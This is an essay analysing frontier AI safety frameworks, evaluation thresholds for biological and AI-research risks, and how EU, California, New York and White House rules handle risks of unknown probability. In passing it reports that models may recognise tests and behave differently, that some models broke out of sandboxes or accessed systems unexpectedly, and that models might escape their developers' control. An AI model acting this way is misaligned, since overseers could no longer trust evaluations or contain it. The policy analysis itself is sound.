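The companies that build the most advanced AI models assess the dangers of their own products, whereas the IPCC reports on a danger that other people create. The companies do this under rules they wrote themselves, known as frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google has a Frontier Safety Framework. All of them began as voluntary policies, though lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

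### A threshold instead of a probability

A framework starts with a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company sets a threshold for that capability and tests each new model against it. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some of these block dangerous requests and answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions.

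Nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe at any point, although some researchers want numerical risk limits instead. The tested capability is a proxy threshold, and it covers only part of the danger. The expected number of attacks in a year is roughly

people who try × chance that each one succeeds

A test of the model gives some information about the second factor, but usually only as a ratio. Suppose that 100 people try each year and that a model makes each of them 2.5 times as likely to succeed. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance without the model, the expected rate rises from one attack in 1,000 years to one in 400. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it rises from one attack in ten years to one in four. The ratio is the same in both cases, so it does not show how many attacks to expect. Gryphon's comparison of modified and natural viruses has the same weakness.

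A test result is more useful when the model clearly fails, because a model that can't help a novice at all adds nothing to this danger, however many people try to use it. The frameworks are therefore sound as long as the company can rule the capability out.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, would help people acquire biological weapons. In one trial, participants wrote a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 42 percent, and those who had Opus 4 instead scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times the score without AI.

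Nobody knew whether better plans would lead to working weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company did not claim to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

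Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections, and left Sonnet 4 at level 2. The protections were meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing them before any of its models required them. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* describes one measure, which restricted outgoing network traffic. If later tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3 protections, Anthropic could go back to level 2.

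Opus 4 still went on sale after the finding that a danger could not be ruled out, but the finding changed the conditions of its release. The 2014 finding about virus research had stopped new funding.

Anthropic also controlled what the stricter level required. Eight days before the release, it amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, a change it described as minor. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not fully done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set capability thresholds for level 4. A US agency would normally have to seek public comment before relaxing a binding rule.

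### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse websites, run code and carry out research in many steps. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests and safeguards, states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. The company treated it as High anyway, calling this a precautionary approach.

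Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent appeared more dangerous than earlier models on some tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also tested it, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. The testing did not establish how much a real novice could achieve with its help. OpenAI released the agent with the safeguards its framework requires for the High level.

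*Risky Business*, published by NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision to apply the High classification without definitive evidence as a model for other developers. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had put the High level's security controls in place. The standard was so vague, according to the review, that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it had.

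### From exception to routine

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeated the decision almost word for word for the company's next main model. That month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached Google's early warning level for help with such weapons. It added safeguards while it investigated whether the model had reached the actual threshold.

The wording has varied more since then. These findings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, and the card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

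| Model | Danger | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (August 2026) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | OpenAI is "treating" both models as High |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Making a known chemical or biological weapon | The model could meaningfully help |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Developing a new weapon | Below the threshold, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Running influence campaigns | Inconclusive |
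| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Doubling the speed of AI progress | Threshold not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |

Anthropic now says outright that its strongest model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This makes the precaution taken with Opus 4 look reasonable, though it doesn't prove that Opus 4 could have given such help 16 months earlier.

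In May 2025, an unclear result was enough for Anthropic to introduce stricter protections. Anthropic's uncertainty now concerns more serious capabilities, but it has had less effect on the company's safeguards. For new weapons, Anthropic kept the previous model's biological safeguards. In a test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. The card's summary mentions no extra safeguard in response.

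For known weapons, the precaution is now routine but still has practical effects. OpenAI's August classification covered the models it was rolling out in ChatGPT, including the new default for free users. Anthropic sells its top model in two versions. Fable, the generally available version, blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Researchers can apply for Mythos, the more permissive version. The blocks hinder biologists with harmless projects because of a danger that nobody has quantified, although Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 40 percent in November and said the protection was as strong as before.

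### Why it is getting harder to rule things out

The companies attribute these findings to saturation, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for a test to distinguish between them. Most such tests were always better at showing safety than danger. A model that fails textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, while one that answers them all correctly might still be of little use in a laboratory. As models improved, fewer failed clearly, and "cannot be ruled out" became the likely result for any strong model.

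A model's failure on a test for dangerous capabilities has also become less reassuring, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in its draft prospectus for investors. Compared with other recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated.

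In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these system cards at length, criticises the threshold judgements that Anthropic now makes in place of clear results. Mowshowitz calls them "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data and then decides by intuition. In one exercise, biologists used Mythos 5.2 on a difficult problem about viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders still gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the threshold for new weapons, but asks what score would have changed Anthropic's mind.

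That seems a fair demand even if the decision was right. Mars engineers may never prove that a container meets the one-in-a-million limit, but they know what the limit is. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, but readers of the later cards still can't tell how close a model is to it.

### Removing the pledge to stop

The original Responsible Scaling Policy also covered the case where a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic wrote that the policy then "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

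By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to apply its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It published a report on the danger anyway. This was sensible, because the company did much of the work the threshold would have required without first settling whether the model had crossed it.

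Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which introduced regular risk reports, to be reviewed by outside experts in some circumstances, and a published "roadmap" of safety goals. The new policy dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

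The main reason was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had already made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

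The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so a second, equally capable model with equally weak safeguards adds fairly little risk. But if the danger is that a model might escape its developer's control, every additional model adds its own chance of escape, however reckless the developer's rivals are. All the companies can also make this argument at once, each pointing to the others, much as the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's game left the expensive chips for somebody else to buy.

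Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts Anthropic's reasoning and finds that more worrying than bad faith would have been, because the industry's strictest promise lasted only until keeping it became a disadvantage. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new version as a plan of action with no real commitments, because the company can change it at any time. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is with or without a policy.

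### Twice as fast, or nearly

The threshold for AI-assisted research remained in a new form, and in the autumn of 2026 it led to a public dispute over who had to prove what. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing that research.

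This threshold is numerical, but it is still a proxy, because faster progress is not a catastrophe in itself. The worry is that each new model helps build the next one sooner and leaves less time to check whether it is safe. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time it reaches the threshold.

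In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached this threshold. It then gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

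Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster too.

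Four days after METR published, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and maintained that this model had not met the threshold. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.88 times as fast. When analysts refitted the trend 100 times to gauge the uncertainty, 32 of the results showed a speedup of 2 times or more. Mowshowitz took this as proof that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling.

With those figures, whether the threshold counts as met depends on who has the burden of proof. Because 32 of the 100 results reach the threshold, Anthropic cannot rule out a doubling, but a critic cannot show that a doubling is more likely than not. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, that doubt would have counted against the company. For Mythos 5.2, the company recorded the doubt and decided that the threshold had not been met. Anyone who disagrees now has to make the case, mostly from evidence that Anthropic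 controls.

A day after telling customers that its new model had not reached a major safety threshold, Anthropic told investors that the company had reached it, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. Still, Anthropic deserves credit for inviting the reviewers in and then declaring the threshold crossed before any released model had clearly crossed it.

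### Slowing down by choice

Anthropic has held back some work since it dropped the pledge. It delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported from the prospectus. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. It had also delayed training its next model by six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). No particular incident prompted the delay.

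These steps cast some doubt on the claim that one company can't sensibly slow down alone. They also suggest that a company can act on an unquantified danger even when no rule forces it to, although nobody outside the company can require it to do so again.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that set out these measures, rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers and governments behave. Wynne made much the same point about indeterminate risks. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company's 2023 policy required a pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, whereas under Amodei's condition it would not have to stop until it was convinced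 of the danger.

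## AI laws and official reports on risks without probabilities

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have made parts of AI companies' safety frameworks compulsory, so they had to decide what a company must do when nobody can say how likely a disaster is. None of them requires a numerical probability. Mostly they require the company to choose its own test for danger, disclose it and follow it.

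### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, calls the lawmakers' problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems can gain new abilities faster than researchers can study the consequences. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, while one that waits for strong evidence may be too late to prevent the harm.

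US cost-benefit guidance tends to favor waiting for more research. Bengio's team doesn't recommend particular policies, so it leaves the choice to governments. Regulating too early is easier to correct than waiting too long, because a legislature can repeal a useless rule but nobody can undo a biological attack. This is a good reason to adopt precautions early when they impose little burden, but a weaker reason to adopt very restrictive ones, such as blocking most biology questions for every user of a model.

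The second edition, from February 2026, expresses uncertainty in ordinary words such as "could" and "plausible", and describes the gaps in the evidence. It says that AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically before 2030. On biological weapons, it notes the precautions that developers took in 2025 and says that nobody knows how much practical obstacles still hinder attackers.

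Calling a risk "plausible" avoids false precision, but a minister can't tell whether the word means a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent chance. Readers misjudge even the IPCC's likelihood terms, which have official definitions. The IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement might suit the report better, since they don't require a probability.

### Six texts and one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that helps novices write much better plans for a biological attack. The developer's testers can't tell whether the plans would work, and no expert will say how likely an attack is, with or without the model. The developer offers the model in Europe, California and New York, and is big enough for all the rules there to apply.

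Four of the texts in the table come from those lawmakers or add detail to their rules. The others are a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, and an agreement that six companies signed at the White House.

| Text | Operative words | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk combines "the probability of an occurrence of harm" with its severity | Binding |
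| EU code of practice | Precaution where data do "not yet permit a complete assessment" | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | "a foreseeable and material risk" | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | "a foreseeable and material risk" | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| NIST framework | Unmeasured risks should be "properly documented" | Voluntary |
| White House accord | "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" | Voluntary |

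### Europe asks for a probability and accepts a word

The EU AI Act's definition of risk, read literally, is hard to apply to this model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and the developer has no probability to combine. The Act's definition of "systemic risk", which the most capable general-purpose models can pose, is easier to apply. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* paraphrases it as covering "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health or safety that can spread widely. The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and developers must assess and mitigate any systemic risks.

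*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as one way for companies to show they comply with the Act. A signatory would take a model through four steps before putting it on the European market.

1. **Identify the risk.** The developer can't leave out a biological attack for lack of data. The code specifies four dangers that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

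2. **Analyse it.** The developer writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate doesn't have to be a number. Validaitor, a company that sells AI testing, lists risk matrices and qualitative descriptions among the acceptable forms. The developer could therefore enter "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the damage.

3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the model with risk tiers that it has defined itself, mainly by what a model can do. It must leave a safety margin for the uncertainties in its tests and safeguards.

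4. **If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and assess it again.** In the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to "deciding whether or not to proceed" on the basis of this assessment.

By default, therefore, the model stays off the market until the developer has judged the risk acceptable. The developer also has the burden of proof, but it writes the standard of proof and is the first to judge whether it has met that standard. It must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of completing it, so the office can at least object to a weak standard.

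The second step seems the weakest, because a developer who has no idea how likely a danger is can still complete it. The code doesn't define its verbal terms numerically, and it has no rule like the European Food Safety Authority's against calling an unquantified danger "unlikely".

In an introductory clause, Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, but they conclude from it only that companies should extrapolate from current trends in AI development when they look for risks. In a stronger introductory clause, they expect companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule the risk out, so an inconclusive result from a simpler test is a reason to run a better one.

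The code sets stricter requirements for forecasting when a capability will arrive than for estimating how likely a disaster is. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state the assumptions behind their estimate.

### Numbers for everything but the likelihood

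California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

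- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The law sets numerical thresholds for computing power, revenue and casualties, but not for how likely a risk must be to count as "material". It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a proxy for dangerous abilities, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The casualty threshold is 50, down from 100 in an earlier draft that the California State Assembly analysed. If someone estimated the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people at 1 in 100,000, one lawyer could call that risk immaterial because it is so improbable, while another could call it material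 because the death toll would be 200 times the legal threshold.

The developer in the example doesn't have to settle this before acting. It must already have published a framework that describes how it decides whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk". When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its assessment, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about the danger, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The developer could therefore safely say "we can't rule it out" if that was its honest view, but it would have difficulty defending "negligible" without evidence.

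SB 53 doesn't forbid the release, but it requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If that framework treats an unresolved doubt as though the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic's did in May 2025, California can penalise the developer for ignoring the doubt. It can't do so if the framework resolves such doubts in the developer's favour. Each developer therefore decides where the burden of proof lies, and can change its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

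SB 53 doesn't count risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion could matter a great deal for this model, because the developer could argue that every fact in the novices' plans came from a textbook. The exclusion is probably better read as covering the facts but not expert-level assistance, since much of what an expert does is choose among published methods and correct mistakes. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, participants with only internet access wrote much worse plans than those who also had the model.

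### New York removes a ban

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits this ban and copies California's definition of catastrophic risk word for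 word.

For the example, the two laws will therefore require nearly the same things. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the danger, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. New York also gives them 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final text's only direct condition on operating a model in the state is that its developer has filed a current disclosure statement, with its owners, addresses and contacts, and paid its share of the office's costs.

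Some critics want to revive the ban as federal law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues for a duty to avoid releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risks", so that there is some recourse against a company that fails to protect the public. A court could then ask whether the developer in the example had taken sensible precautions, whatever its own framework required.

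Hochul had a point about specificity, though. American judges often decide whether conduct was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Under the ban, they would have no probability to use. They could still find it unreasonable to skip a cheap safeguard that every competitor used. But the ban was meant for the harder question of whether a developer that had installed all the usual safeguards should still have held the model back, and judges would struggle to answer it.

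### What NIST does with the unmeasured

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. Like the EU, NIST defines risk by probability and consequences, but it also gives direct instructions, which the EU does not, for cases in which measurement fails. Organisations should document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, and consider ways to track risks for which no good metric exists yet. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that it is "either a high or low risk".

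That warning rules out treating an unquantifiable danger as remote, as the NRC mistakenly did at Diablo Canyon. It also rules out concluding that a model must be dangerous because nobody has measured the danger. In the example, the developer would record that it can't estimate the chance of an attack, explain why, and plan how to watch for better evidence.

It is less clear whether the developer could release the model in the meantime. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, but it also advises that development and deployment should cease safely where "catastrophic risks are present", until they can be managed sufficiently. This advice could be read to cover any catastrophic risk that nobody can exclude, though a developer could answer that NIST also says not to assume that an unmeasured risk is high. The framework supports both readings, and because it is voluntary,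 no regulator has to choose between them.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act could give NIST's advice some indirect force, because both require large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. But a developer could probably meet that requirement by explaining how it documents unmeasured risks, without accepting any limit on them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes one page of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, according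 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

The accord has no provision for a danger of unknown probability. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments at length, and none mentions likelihood, a threshold or an acceptable level of risk. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
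- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the work and making sure that somebody fixes any problems.

The developer in the example would have to monitor the model's biological abilities. The outcome then depends on whether an inconclusive test counts as a problem that needs fixing, which the accord doesn't address. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If the company intended to release models whenever the evidence was unclear, an auditor could find that its controls were working. The accord also doesn't specify a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two auditors could examine the same model in different ways.

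More detail may come soon. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are also due to hire their auditors by December 31. The announcement didn't specify what the standards would require or whether they would cover uncertain findings. Its only stated aim was to stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all reported such incidents, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted biological attacks.

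The government is also preparing a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring note that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include many of the accord's principles. If legislators make the accord's terms compulsory, they could add a rule for what happens when an audited test can't exclude the danger, which the accord now lacks.

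### Can anyone foresee the unprecedented?

Both the European and the American definitions depend on the word "foreseeable". This may exempt the dangers that most need a law, because a developer could argue that nobody can foresee an event with no precedent and no known probability.

In the example, this argument would probably fail. SB 53 specifically names help with biological weapons, so the legislature has already foreseen it. In American negligence law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a person could have expected something of that general kind, even if they couldn't have predicted the details or the odds. The developer's published finding that it couldn't rule out the danger would also be evidence against the argument.

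The word "material" is the greater weakness, because a company could read it as "likely enough to matter" and then point out that nobody has shown any likelihood. Until 2025, a sentence in the US environmental review rules kept low-probability catastrophes in reviews if they were well supported. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent. Adding a similar sentence for catastrophes whose probability is "low or unknown" would help, and it wouldn't oblige anybody to study pure conjecture.

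Defenders of the word "foreseeable" reply that a law has to limit speculation somewhere. The US worst-case rule of 1978 ran into trouble because it had no such limit, and the EU's court set one when it refused to allow bans based on purely hypothetical risk. The argument is especially strong where a company faces fines, since it seems unfair to punish a developer for failing to assess a danger that nobody had described.

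But lawmakers don't have to apply the same limit to every duty. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the Act's requirements to how uncertain a risk is as well as how severe. A company could, for instance, have a duty to look for unfamiliar dangers without having to prove that they are absent. The EU code does some of this. Besides the four specified dangers, signatories must search for others, using forecasts, incident records and reports of near misses. (In cases of doubt about what belongs on the list, the code sends them back to the Act's definition of risk, so the missing probability could still cause trouble there.)

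California's law is much less suited to discovering new dangers. Its list of catastrophic incidents is closed, and the state's annual review of definitions covers which models and developers the law applies to, not which dangers. Its incident reporting rules also leave out some of the most useful warnings. If thieves stole the weights of the model in the example, the theft itself would count as a critical safety incident only if it resulted in death or injury. New York copied that definition. Requiring developers to report every theft of a frontier model's weights would give both states earlier warning without anyone having to foresee what the thieves planned to do.

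## The dispute over putting numbers on AI catastrophe

The AI laws in Europe, California and New York don't require anyone to estimate the probability of disaster, but AI researchers often volunteer an estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Such an estimate is usually called "p(doom)", the probability of doom, a term that Harford (2026) describes as suddenly mainstream in *The problem with P(doom)*. Whether Hubinger's figure is credible matters because a government that believed it would have reason to take drastic measures.

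### Three routes to a forecast

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They do not object to using such forecasts in research or in a company's own decisions. But they argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that if the restriction rests on a forecast, the forecaster must supply that explanation. They see only three ways to do so.

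Forecasters can estimate some risks by counting past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases, so people have tried substitutes, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. These are weak evidence of whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, as Knight did, that similarity between cases is a matter of degree, but they think this case is less similar to its closest comparisons than any other that forecasters attempt.

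A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Physicists can then estimate, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no equivalent theory for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match humans by estimating how much computation a brain performs, but even a correct prediction wouldn't show whether people would stay in control.

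That leaves expert judgement. The most careful exercise Narayanan and Kapoor knew of was a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events) spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet so that computers run faster.

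### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not a reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. If one forecaster always gave the true probability, and another did the same except that they never went below 1 percent, it would take around 100 million forecasts under a common scoring method to show reliably that the first was better.

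This goes too far, because the calculation compares overall scores on two different sets of questions, most of which concern events that aren't rare. Checking only the events to which a forecaster gave a 1 percent chance would be much quicker. By the rule of thumb for testing Mars containers, if none of 300 unrelated events of this kind happened, the forecaster's estimates were very probably too high. The point about elections is much harder to answer, because a forecaster could pass the 300-event test on floods and coups and still be unable to judge the risk from AI.

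The same difficulty affects a newer source of forecasts, AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the chance of catastrophe, and noted that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters. However, that accuracy is measured on questions whose outcomes are already known.

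### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They leave the reasons the estimates might be too low to a footnote, where they argue that only those who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers.

Much of the argument depends on that footnote. Unreliable estimates justify confidence no more than alarm, so the case against restrictions needs a rule for which side loses when evidence is missing. The essay also asserts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected in the comments that this is also a forecast, and that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay. Meanwhile, they recommended policies that suit a wide range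 of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Cotra (2026) is much more worried about extinction than the advocates of strict rules of evidence, but still sees merit in such rules. *Science and speculation* compares science to a court that excludes rumours. Excluding weak evidence lets people with very different starting beliefs agree on what remains, but it takes time. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus.

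### Tokson's reply

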